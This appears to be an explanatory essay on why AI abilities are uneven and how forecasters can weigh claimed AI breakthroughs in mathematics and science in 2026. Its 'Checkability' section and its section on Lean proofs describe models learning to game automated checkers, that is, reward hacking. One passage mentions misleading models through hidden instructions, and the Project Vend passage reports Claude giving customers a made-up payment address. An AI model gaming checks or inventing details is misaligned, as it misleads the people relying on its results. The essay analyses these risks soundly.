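| Laboratories' choices | The ability jumps after a developer adds the task to training | Abilities that no developer worked on rise just as much |
| Written context | The model succeeds once someone writes out the missing facts | The model fails with all the facts in front of it |
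| Hostile setting | The model fails only when someone tries to mislead it | The model makes the same mistakes with cooperative users |
| Physical work | The model plans the job well but can't carry it out through a robot | The plan itself is bad |

### Checkability

If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a hard problem on each try, the chance that 10,000 independent tries all fail is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.000045. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 99.995%, and on average ten of the answers will be right.

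Those ten answers are useless to someone who can't tell them from the other 9,990. With a reliable checker, the training software can pick them out and adjust the model to produce more like them. If that raises the success rate to 1 in 100, a 99% chance of a right answer takes about 460 tries, compared with about 4,600 before, so each round of training reduces the number of tries needed in the next.

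But the checker has to be extremely reliable, because wrong answers far outnumber right ones. The table shows a hypothetical case with 10,000 tries and ten right answers, all of which the checker accepts.

| Share of wrong answers that the checker accepts | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 50% |
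| 1 in 100 | 100 | 9% |

A grader that catches 99% of wrong answers would be excellent in most settings, but here 91% of the answers it passes on for training would be wrong. A program that verifies formal proofs almost never accepts a wrong one, which is a large part of its value.

The arithmetic is also correct only if the tries are independent. If the 10,000 tries are really 100 different approaches, each repeated 100 times with the same outcome, the chance of a success falls to 9.5%. The rate of 1 in 1,000 may also be an average over many problems. A model that succeeds on 1 in 10 tries at one problem in every 100, and never solves the others, has the same average. Ten thousand tries at every problem would still leave 99% unsolved.

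Gaming the checker is worse than random error because training reinforces it. If a model finds the right answer once in 1,000 tries but fools the checker with a trick once in 100, training rewards the trick ten times for every right answer. The trick becomes more common, and the score rises even though the model's real ability may not.

Models' strength in mathematics and programming fits this explanation, but it fits the other causes too. Both fields have plenty of written material and commercial or scientific value, and neither requires physical work. Jigsaw puzzles are a more useful example, though not one Toner gives. A program can check a finished jigsaw instantly, the whole puzzle fits in a file, and nobody is trying to deceive the solver, so all four of Toner's causes favour the model. Yet in informal tests in July 2026, the screenwriter John August (2026) found that models able to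 work for hours on security flaws were "shockingly bad" at jigsaws. An ability that can be checked automatically can be trained cheaply, but developers still have to train it.

### Training data and laboratories' choices

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) set up an experiment in which the training data are completely known. The 15 puzzle is a four-by-four grid with 15 numbered tiles and one empty space, and the player slides tiles until they are in order. Bhatia had an algorithm solve a million randomly scrambled boards, wrote each solution as a string of symbols, and trained a small language model from scratch to predict the next symbol. The model solved 99.9% of 3,000 test boards that were not in its training data, nearly always with exactly the moves the algorithm would have made.

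Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from being solved. The model made a few moves, tried to slide a tile that couldn't move, and lost. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so its confidence didn't indicate that they were wrong.

Random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would probably contain none. The model had learned to imitate the algorithm on the boards that were common in its training, and the boards that look easiest to a person were the rarest there. A tiny model of one puzzle can't show that large models make mistakes for the same reason, but it does show that a model can score almost perfectly on typical cases and still fail on trivial ones.

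If missing data causes a weakness, adding examples should remove it. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, an essay about models from early 2025, accepts that the models would easily learn the simple tasks they failed if developers trained them on those tasks, but raises the concern that all their other training hadn't been enough. Fixing one weakness with more examples therefore doesn't show whether the model can do the next unfamiliar task.

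If the weakness remains even with plenty of examples, the model's architecture becomes a more likely cause. Most LLMs are transformers, and Quanta Magazine reports a proof that a transformer with a single layer can't solve certain problems that combine several facts if it has too few parameters for the number of possible questions. Modern models have scores of layers, and one of the researchers behind the proof said extending it to them would not be easy.

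Commercial decisions partly determine what a model is trained on. In a 2026 talk, *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, Karpathy attributed unevenness to a combination of whether a task is "verifiable" and whether "labs care" about it. He gave the example of chess, which GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5. He thinks the main reason was that someone at OpenAI had added a huge amount of chess data to the training, though many people took the improvement as a sign of general progress. He said he had read this on the internet, so the evidence is anecdotal. The example still helps separate the two factors, because chess was equally verifiable for both models. Verifiability therefore can't explain the improvement, but a change in the data could.

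An AI-written summary of the talk, which Karpathy posted and MarketNews reprinted, gives a rough formula in which a spike in capability is approximately verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value. Nobody has said how to measure these factors, but multiplying them implies that a field completely lacking one factor won't spike, however strong the others are. The jigsaw result would fit if developers had little reason to train models on jigsaws. August presents the weakness as something still to be explained, though, and testing this explanation would require training a model on jigsaws to see whether it improved.

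### Context the model lacks and context it ignores

Source code is text, so a user can paste it straight into a model. Toner contrasts this with the work of a colleague who manages grants at Georgetown University. The colleague has to use several awkward websites and know which guidance is out of date and whom to ask for an exception. Much of that knowledge isn't written down, and a system built around it might be useless to another university.

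Legal work is a fair test of this explanation because so much of its material is already text. Yet in the worker-rated tasks of Mertens and colleagues, legal work had the lowest success rate, and the written parts of installation and repair had the highest. So written context doesn't predict that ranking. Ease of checking doesn't clearly predict it either, since repair advice has no automatic test. The raters may explain part of the difference, if legal managers accept fewer drafts without edits.

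The car-wash question shows a different problem, because it already contains everything needed to answer it. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied seven models with published parameters, so they could read the exact probabilities of "walk" and "drive". Six of the seven favoured walking to a car wash 100 metres away. The researchers then changed the goal and the distance separately to see which mattered more. Changing the distance to 100 kilometres moved those six models' answers 8.7 to 38 times as much as changing the goal to buying a coffee.

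That range depends heavily on the wording. A distance of 100 kilometres is an extreme replacement. When Li and colleagues used vaguer phrases for both, the range was 1.2 to 19. They treat the ratios only as a rough sign that distance mattered more than the goal.

Their better evidence comes from asking models whether to walk or drive to a car wash and to a coffee shop, at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both errands, whereas a model that took into account that the car must be at the car wash would choose driving there at every distance. Qwen3-32B switched to driving at 2 kilometres for the car wash and 5 kilometres for coffee, so the goal affected its answer but didn't determine it. GPT-OSS-120B, the one model that got the car wash right, followed the same pattern but started with only a weak preference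 for walking.

A model can reach a right answer through a habit of choosing the cautious option. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removes a hidden requirement and reverses the right answer. Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time the requirement applied, but in 18% of trials where the edit had removed it, the model acted as if it still applied. Human raters did so about 10% of the time. Forecasters should pair their private questions in the same way. For example, a question about whether to walk or cycle to the repair shop to get the bicycle fixed should be paired with one about going there to buy a bell.

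The same study includes a bad checker, an AI judge that the researchers had told about the hidden requirement. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong on questions where the requirement no longer applied. With neutral instructions, the judge graded all 480 answers correctly. Training against the first version of the judge would have taught a model to apply the requirement everywhere.

Missing knowledge doesn't seem to be the main problem. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that were impossible to carry out, such as using a slotted spoon to carry water. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided going along with the request in 54.8% of cases. Models that did go along could often supply the relevant facts when asked about them without the distracting task. The researchers chose requests that made models fail, so the scores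 aren't everyday error rates.

Adding context to the prompt helps only a little. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times under each of several conditions. The model never answered correctly when given the question alone, but did so 30% of the time when also told the car's model, its location and where it was parked. Telling it instead to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering raised this to 85%. A follow-up with Sonnet 4.6, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that the same instruction worked in all 100 trials on its own, but in at most 30% when it was part of a longer prompt like those companies use in products.

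Both studies used only a question whose right answer is "drive", so the instruction might also produce "drive" where walking is right. Li and colleagues tested three related instructions on four models, using their paired questions. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a statistically reliable improvement, and it was small.

### Hostile settings and physical work

Toner argues that AI will advance more slowly in settings where some people want it to fail, as long as they can still trick models, for example by hiding instructions in text that the model reads. A scientist who uses AI for research wants it to succeed, but some people who use a customer-service system on the open web want it to fail, and a military system's enemy has strong reasons to mislead it.

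Machines beat the best human players at chess and Go, even though their opponents are trying to beat them at every move. In these games, the opponent can only make legal moves, and a program can practise against itself millions of times. An attacker on the open web, however, can invent a kind of attack that never came up in training. Hostility is therefore a bigger obstacle where opponents can change the method of attack.

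People can also easily blame opponents for an AI's ordinary mistakes. In Anthropic's Project Vend, which Toner describes, Claude ran a small office shop. When staff asked for metal cubes, it sold them at a loss without having looked up what they cost. It also sometimes gave customers a payment address it had made up. The cube sales might look like the result of manipulation, but these mistakes would have lost the shop money even if every customer had been honest.

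*RoboQuest* (2026) tests general models that control a robot. On four of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 28.8% of runs when every object was in view at the start. The success rate fell to 16.3% when the robot had to move to see something, and to 22.3% when it had to remove a cover. Searching makes the work harder, but most runs failed even without it. These scores reflect both the model's planning and its control of the robot. Having a person carry out the model's instructions would help separate the two.

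Physical work also slows down training. If each try takes one minute, 10,000 tries occupy a robot for nearly a week, and someone may have to reset the objects each time. Toner's examples from chemistry show how much this varies. Machines can already mix many powders and liquids and measure the results automatically, but her husband's research involves building a part, finding out why it doesn't quite work and building another.

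### Two formal accounts

We can use the six causes to predict where weaknesses should appear. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) looks at what users experience when they can't see where the weaknesses are. In the model, all tasks lie on a line, with similar tasks close together. The right answer changes along the line as a random walk, so neighbouring tasks tend to have similar answers. The AI has the right answers at randomly scattered points and makes the best possible estimate in between. Its expected squared error at a task is the distance to the nearest such point on the left times the distance to the nearest one on the right, divided by the gap between those points. This error is 0.5 halfway across a gap of 2, and rises to 2 halfway across a gap of 8.

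Gans compares this to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A person who feels safe only on spans averaging less than 6 metres should refuse to cross, even though the builder's average of 5 metres is under that limit. When points are scattered randomly, the average gap a user meets is exactly twice the average gap between points.

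If there are λ known points per unit of length, the average error a user encounters is 1/(3λ). A user who can't tell good answers from bad should adopt the AI only if the error they can tolerate, *q*, is at least that large. A bigger model has more known points, which lowers the error everywhere but leaves the relative unevenness unchanged. Doubling the bridge's supports shortens its spans to 1 and 4 metres, and people still spend 80% of the crossing on the longer ones. But the average span underfoot is now 3.4 metres, so the cautious person can cross. An AI's abilities can therefore stay uneven after its weaknesses have stopped mattering in practice.

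A user who could see the likely error on each task would use the AI only where that error was tolerable, and would benefit even if using it for everything weren't worthwhile. Without such a signal, users have to learn from experience where the model is reliable. Gans shows that this learning is slow when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks. Bhatia's puzzle model was very confident in its first wrong moves, which suggests that a model's own confidence can't always serve as that signal.

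Gans derives these results mathematically and cites the consultant trial as motivation, but doesn't test them on a real AI model. The basic version also scatters the known points at random, so it can't explain why mathematics is ahead of event planning. Gans notes that the density of these points could be allowed to vary between regions, and the six causes are in effect reasons why it would vary.

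Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, try to explain those differences by treating training as a limited budget. They measure what share of each training step's effect falls on each ability, with the shares adding up to one. They assume that abilities change smoothly with the model's parameters, that training doesn't harm any of the abilities under study, and that each unit of budget produces a gain between a fixed minimum and maximum. They conclude from these assumptions that concentrated training produces uneven gains, and that favouring one ability lowers the gain guaranteed to the others unless improving one also improves the others.

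Part of this trade-off follows from the definition, because shares that add up to one can't all rise. The guaranteed gain can also fall without the actual gain falling. The proof that uneven budgets must produce uneven gains has a gap unless the minimum and maximum gain per unit are equal. Suppose law receives two units of training that each add one point, and mathematics later receives one unit that adds two points. Both gain two points, although law received twice the budget.

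Shu and Wei make testable predictions but report no experiment. One prediction is that uneven shares early in training should predict uneven abilities later better than the model's size does. Until someone measures this, the theory is mainly a reminder that developers have to choose what to train. The steady gains that Mertens and colleagues found across thousands of tasks count against a strict version of the theory, in which every gain takes something away from another ability, although a growing total budget could also produce those gains.

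### Scoring three fields

A forecaster can use the six causes by rating each field from 0 to 2 on each cause, where 2 is most favourable to AI. For checkability, 2 means a machine can give a reliable verdict within minutes, 1 means a reliable verdict exists but is slow or expensive, and 0 means there is no agreed verdict. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Cause | Formal proof | Drug trials | Event planning |
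|---|---|---|---|
| Checkability | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Training data | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Laboratories' choices | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Written context | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Hostile setting | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Physical work | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 5 | 3 |

Formal proof gets the maximum score because a program can check each proof, and the proofs that pass can become new training data. Drug trials produce reliable results, but they require giving people the drug and take months or years. Their protocols are written down, but patients' records are mostly private, and companies have an interest in presenting their results favourably.

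Event planning has checkable parts, such as the budget, but no agreed measure of a good event. Toner points out that much of the work is digital, but walking through a venue and knowing the suppliers are harder for a model that works only through a computer. Suppliers also bargain for their own benefit.

Formal proof has the highest rating on every cause, so it should advance first however the causes are weighted. The recent progress on mathematical conjectures that August mentions fits this forecast, but it was known before the ratings were made, so it can't confirm them.

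The order of the other two, drug trials and event planning, is much less certain. Drug trials lead by one point on each of checkability, laboratories' choices and written context, and trail by one on physical work. Event planning would move ahead only if physical work mattered more than those three causes combined. It might for completing a whole trial, because skill with documents doesn't shorten the months in which patients take the drug. If we rate only designing the trial and writing its protocol, the physical work rating rises from 0 to 2 and the total to 7, well ahead of event planning.

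## Checking a claimed breakthrough

The high score for formal proof fits the news of 2026, when AI companies announced solutions to several famous mathematical problems. Before using such an announcement, a forecaster has to find out how much of it to believe. Six questions help, and it's best to ask them in this order:

1. Is the result correct, and who checked it?
2. Does the checked statement match the claim?
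3. How many problems did the developers try, and at what cost?
4. What did people supply?
5. Was the result new?
6. Does it matter to the field?

Correctness comes first because a wrong result makes the other questions pointless. The number of attempts, the cost and the human contribution affect how likely the AI is to succeed again. Novelty and importance come last but still need checking, since a correct and fully automatic result may be old or trivial.

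### The mathematical claims of 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made them the subject of one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The problem is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that a large group of AI agents, copies of a model that work on their own with tools, had found a case where it does. In that case, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force pushes it. A vortex then spirals inwards, getting thinner and faster while its energy stays finite.

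On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model. Mint counts 719, on at least 372 open problems. Hindustan Times' *As AI cracks hard Math, how will my son’s generation thrive?* reports that OpenAI had withdrawn three by mid-October. That may explain the difference.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread.

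Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP, two classes of calculation, are different. The determinant of a two-by-two matrix is *ad* − *bc*, and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger matrices, both are sums of many more products, over six billion for a 13-by-13 matrix. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant, which is in VP. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that there are none for the permanent, which is in VNP.

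First Proof tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, and expert mathematicians grade the answers. By October the best systems were solving nine of the ten problems, up from six or seven in June and only a few in February, according to Hindustan Times.

### Who checked the proofs

The September and November proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that a proof follows from basic axioms without gaps. Like any software, Lean has had bugs, so programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages. The same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

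The Riemann proof has had the most checks. It has about 17.4 million lines of code in 175,187 files. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compiled all of them without errors, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He then ran separately developed checkers. One accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes. A third reached its computing limit on five files but accepted them after he raised the limit.

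Two groups certified the statement and the proof the day after the announcement. One was the non-profit that develops Lean, and the other was the Mathlib Initiative, which uses Lean to formalise mathematics. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the groups ran the checks on an inert copy, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. Two of their checkers have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof.

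On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Checks by Sutherland and by Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo were favourable, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Errors are easier to find in shorter code, but mathematicians still can't readily follow it as an argument. The second version of Rubinstein's own account of the ideas ran to 265 pages and was incomplete.

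Others have produced accounts of 1,687 and 1,155 pages with a lot of help from AI. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, which follows events to 30 November, these had not had a full independent human review, but nobody had substantiated a fatal error in the proof. A self-described physics graduate student claimed on the first day to have found one, but Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale*, reports that experts think the proof has held up. Alpöge had said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, a figure that was widely reported, but he later explained that this was a joke.

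Anthropic's proof about VP and VNP has passed three independently written checkers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). But NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation: "No human mathematician has checked the proof." For Navier–Stokes, GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. Gregory Eyink, a mathematical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, said in Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the 166-page paper, "certainly not on the human side".

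By mid-October, OpenAI had withdrawn 0.4% of that month's 722 manuscripts and revised 1.9%. These rates are low, but they count only errors found in the first week or two. Many manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI said that the results without one could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

### Whether the checked statement is the famous one

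Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but not that this statement is the famous problem, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out. For example, one can prove that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because no such primes exist. A mistake in a definition could make the formal version of a famous conjecture true for the same trivial reason, and every checker would still accept the proof. A file could also assume what it is supposed to prove.

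The Riemann proof also does best on this question. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described that statement more than a year before the proof appeared, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have tailored it to fit the proof. According to HeadTopics, Sutherland confirmed that the proof establishes Mathlib's statement and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

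A proof can compile in Lean and still depend on assumptions that Lean has not checked. On 29 November, the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of zeta functions. A check the next day found that the code compiled but added three axioms, each standing in for a published theorem. Root.cz notes that someone still has to confirm that these axioms match the theorems.

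Anthropic acknowledges in its paper on VP and VNP that whether the formal statements match the written claims "was judged only by AI readers", according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). OpenAI's separate proof is somewhat reassuring, because a mistake in the definitions would probably have to occur in both proofs. Formal statements written by people who had no part in either proof would be more reassuring, since two language models may misread a definition in the same way.

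In October, researchers found some mismatches between the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean version. They did not show that the result is wrong, but the mismatches mean that Lean's verification does not automatically apply to the argument in the paper.

The theorem also covers less than many people took the announcement to mean. The official problem has four versions. In A and B, a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, while in C and D the motion can break down, and an outside force is allowed. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D, which the prize rules permit. Even if the proof is correct, it doesn't show whether the motion can break down without an outside force, and *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) describes that case as unresolved. According to Hindustan Times, some mathematicians argue that allowing an outside force sidesteps the question most of them had in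 mind.

Checking that a proof matches its intended statement matters more when an AI writes the proof, because its training may have taught it to game the checker. Lean users discussed this risk before the autumn claims. In an archived discussion from the Lean community (2025), one member recalled that when someone proposed a blockchain system for verified proofs, others immediately thought of ways to cheat it. Another wanted Comparator, a tool that does this check, to be thoroughly tested before anyone needed it.

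### How many attempts, and at what cost

FrontierMath Erdős shows why the number of attempts matters. The benchmark has 68 open problems and is named after Paul Erdős, a mathematician who left hundreds of unsolved questions. AI solved two of the problems (3%) within the benchmark's fixed budget. Across all attempts, it reportedly solved five (7%), using more than $220,000 of compute, or more than $44,000 per solved problem.

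To estimate the chance that AI will solve another open problem, a forecaster needs to know how many problems it tried as well as how many it solved. If the reports are right, AI has solved five open problems, but it tried 68, and its success rate on the fixed budget was about 3%. The number tried matters for the October manuscripts too. Solving 372 problems would be a success rate of 93% if OpenAI's model had tried 400, but under 4% if it had tried 10,000.

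In the September effort, OpenAI tried all six Millennium Prize Problems then open, along with a few other major problems and some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and first solved a version of the Euler problem, which is the Navier–Stokes problem for fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. One success in six is a poor estimate of the model's success rate because the other five problems didn't get the same effort.

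The 88 hours that the Navier–Stokes solution took are also elapsed time. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. If all of them had worked throughout, they would have worked 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century for a single agent. The true figure is lower because agents joined along the way.

The agents produced about 300 billion tokens (the short pieces of text in which a model writes) across all the problems, including roughly 130 billion in solving Navier–Stokes. Willison calculates that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, though nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run. At the same price, Navier–Stokes would account for $6.5 million. Aaronson says the solution cost at least $15 million, which is right only if that includes the work on the other problems. The larger figure is the better guide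 to what another breakthrough would cost, because nobody knew in advance which problem the agents would solve.

A success rate should also count failed attempts on the same problem. Anthropic describes an earlier request to Claude about the Riemann hypothesis. Claude couldn't prove it, but found a smaller new result about the zeta function.

First Proof avoids much of this trouble because the organisers choose the problems, but ten problems is a small sample. A system that could solve 70% of such problems would still get nine or more out of ten about 15% of the time. If five equally good systems took part and their results were independent, at least one would score that high about 55% of the time. The October problems may also have been easier than those in June. The rise from a few correct answers to nine is large enough to suggest real progress since February, but the step from June to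 October is weaker evidence.

### What people supplied

OpenAI's staff made several decisions that a research leader would normally make. They chose the Millennium problems after hearing rumours that two had been solved. They asked some groups of agents to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

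Aaronson writes that everyone agrees the work built on an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, but who contributed what after that is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working with Alpöge on the Euler equations. According to Scientific American, he alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied the rumours and said its model had solved the Euler problem independently by totally different means. But the Navier–Stokes solution used a method similar to the pair's.

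OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this is unlikely. Outsiders can't easily check either statement. Even by OpenAI's account, the rumours helped it decide where to use its compute, and a system starting without them might have spread its effort over many hopeless problems.

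Alpöge says he guided Claude towards the right approach to the Riemann hypothesis. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a related result in a simpler area of mathematics that mirrors whole numbers. Stepanov's proof uses a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. The work took about six weeks. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts it worked out.

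His account suggests that Claude did the hardest part, but it doesn't show that Claude could have found the proof for someone who knew no number theory. To test that, one could give the model other unsolved problems with no guidance and count how many it solves.

### Whether the result is new and important

A solution to a famous problem is fairly easy to confirm as new, because specialists would know of an earlier one. The exact date of a result can still matter. OpenAI's agents solved the Euler problem without an outside force, but OpenAI accepts that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the version with one.

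People are more likely to mistake old work for new when the question is less famous. When the astronomer Cecilia Garraffo asked AI systems to work out a hard problem about a spinning black hole, Claude wrote an impressive-looking paper that turned out to repackage existing ideas. Her expertise let her see what was missing, according to Hindustan Times. A forecaster without that expertise should ask a specialist to search the literature rather than rely on the AI that wrote the paper.

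Many theorems in number theory assume a generalised version of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof covers that version too, so those theorems no longer need the assumption. The Navier–Stokes result matters for understanding the equations, but has no obvious effect on how engineers design aircraft. A real fluid can't reach infinite speed, so the breakdown shows where the equations stop describing it.

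In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow calls Anthropic's proof the year's most important result in his field "for now". It doesn't settle the more famous question of whether P equals NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The proof shows that a circuit of additions and multiplications for the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* matrix needs at least this many steps:

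2^Ω((log n)^(4/3))

The Ω means "at least a constant times". With that constant set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, the bound equals *n* raised to the power (log *n*)^(1/3). For a 256-by-256 matrix the power is 2, so the bound is *n*², the number of entries in the matrix. It reaches *n*³ only when *n* is about 134 million. The power rises without limit, so the bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, even *n*¹⁰⁰, which is enough to separate the two classes. But the theorem doesn't show that the permanent is hard to calculate for any matrix people would use. OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication, announced the next day, is more directly relevant to how much computation a task takes.

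Most of the October manuscripts are harder to judge. According to Mint, researchers had built on the results in one or two cases. That is very little reuse for 372 problems, though the researchers had had only a short time. Some mathematicians also object that a proof nobody understands adds little to their field.

### What is confirmed and what is only announced

The table gives the position at the end of November 2026, or at the latest report before then.

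| Claim | Confirmed | Not yet confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | Lean accepts OpenAI's formal proof | That the paper and the formal proof fully agree |
| The 722 manuscripts | OpenAI withdrew 3 and revised 14 by mid-October | That the large majority are correct and new |
| First Proof, October | Expert graders accepted nine out of ten answers from the best performers | That the rate would hold on a larger set |
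| Riemann hypothesis | Several independent checkers accept the proof, and it matches Mathlib's statement | A complete explanation that people have reviewed |
| VP and VNP | Three independent checkers accept Anthropic's formal proof | That the formal statements match the paper's claims |

Forecasters could reasonably treat the Riemann hypothesis as proved. The evidence for the other two famous results is also strong, but the checks so far might not reveal a mistake in how those results are stated.

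The Clay Mathematics Institute had not ruled on Navier–Stokes when Hindustan Times reported on it, and VentureBeat wrote on 27 November that the institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as open. Neither is evidence against the proofs. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, the prize rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. A forecaster who waited for the prize would learn about the breakthrough years late. OpenAI also says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

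### Materials and enzymes

Lean can check a mathematical proof, but a claimed new crystal or enzyme has to be checked in the laboratory. Someone has to make it, identify it and find out whether it was already known. Checking can be slow even in theoretical physics, where the work is on paper. VentureBeat describes an 83-page paper on quantum gravity, written with GPT-6 Astra, as unverified and actively contested.

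GNoME, a specialised Google DeepMind system, predicts which arrangements of atoms form stable crystals. Merchant and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, reported 2.2 million new candidate structures and picked out about 380,000 as the most stable. Laboratories elsewhere had already made 736 of these, or about 0.2%. The rest existed only as calculations. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, examined a sample and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

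Google DeepMind replied that it stood by the paper and that scientists around the world had independently made hundreds of the materials. That is good evidence that some of the predictions are correct, but it doesn't address the objection about usefulness, because a stable crystal can have no use.

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make predicted compounds. Its robots mixed and heated powders, and its software identified the products from their X-ray patterns. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reports success with 41 of 58 targets in 17 days. Including the number of targets attempted was good practice because it let readers calculate the success rate of 71%.

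The weak point was how A-Lab identified its products. Leeman and colleagues (2024) reviewed them in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They found the automatic X-ray analysis unreliable. The predictions also gave each element its own place in the crystal, but different elements can share places, and the version with shared places was often a known material. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, replied that a person could analyse the samples better, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. On that account, A-Lab is evidence that robots can run the experiments, but poor evidence that it discovered 41 new materials.

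The enzyme dispute of September 2026 is about how much people contributed to the discovery. Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Even if the enzymes are real and important, Claude's part in finding them could be small.

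Dated laboratory notes and the full record of what Claude received would help a reviewer determine whether each idea in the announcement first appeared in the group's material or in Claude's output. Without that comparison, a forecaster can count the case as AI-assisted research, but not as evidence that a model can find new enzymes by itself.

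## Estimating the effect on operating costs

A correct and important discovery may still save nobody any money. To estimate a saving, a forecaster multiplies three shares and then subtracts the costs:

net saving = share of total cost affected × proportional saving there × share of cases in which the discovery is deployed − cost of finding and running it

Suppose a company spends $200 million a year on computing. A new algorithm halves the cost of a program that accounts for 10% of that bill, and the company can use it in 60% of the program's runs. The gross saving is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.60, or 3% of the bill, which is $6 million a year. If the search for the algorithm cost $1 million and maintaining the new code costs $500,000 a year, the company saves $4.5 million in the first year and $5.5 million in each later year.

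Announcements usually give a speed-up instead of a saving. A program that runs *s* times as fast needs 1/*s* of the time, so the proportional saving is 1 − 1/*s*, or 50% for a twofold speed-up, 75% for a fourfold one and 99.9% for a thousandfold one. Beyond a fourfold speed-up, the other two shares usually matter more than any further gain in speed.

The cost of a discovery includes the searches that failed. According to *New Math from OpenAI*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems for its October manuscripts, which cover 372 families of problems, so most of the attempts failed.

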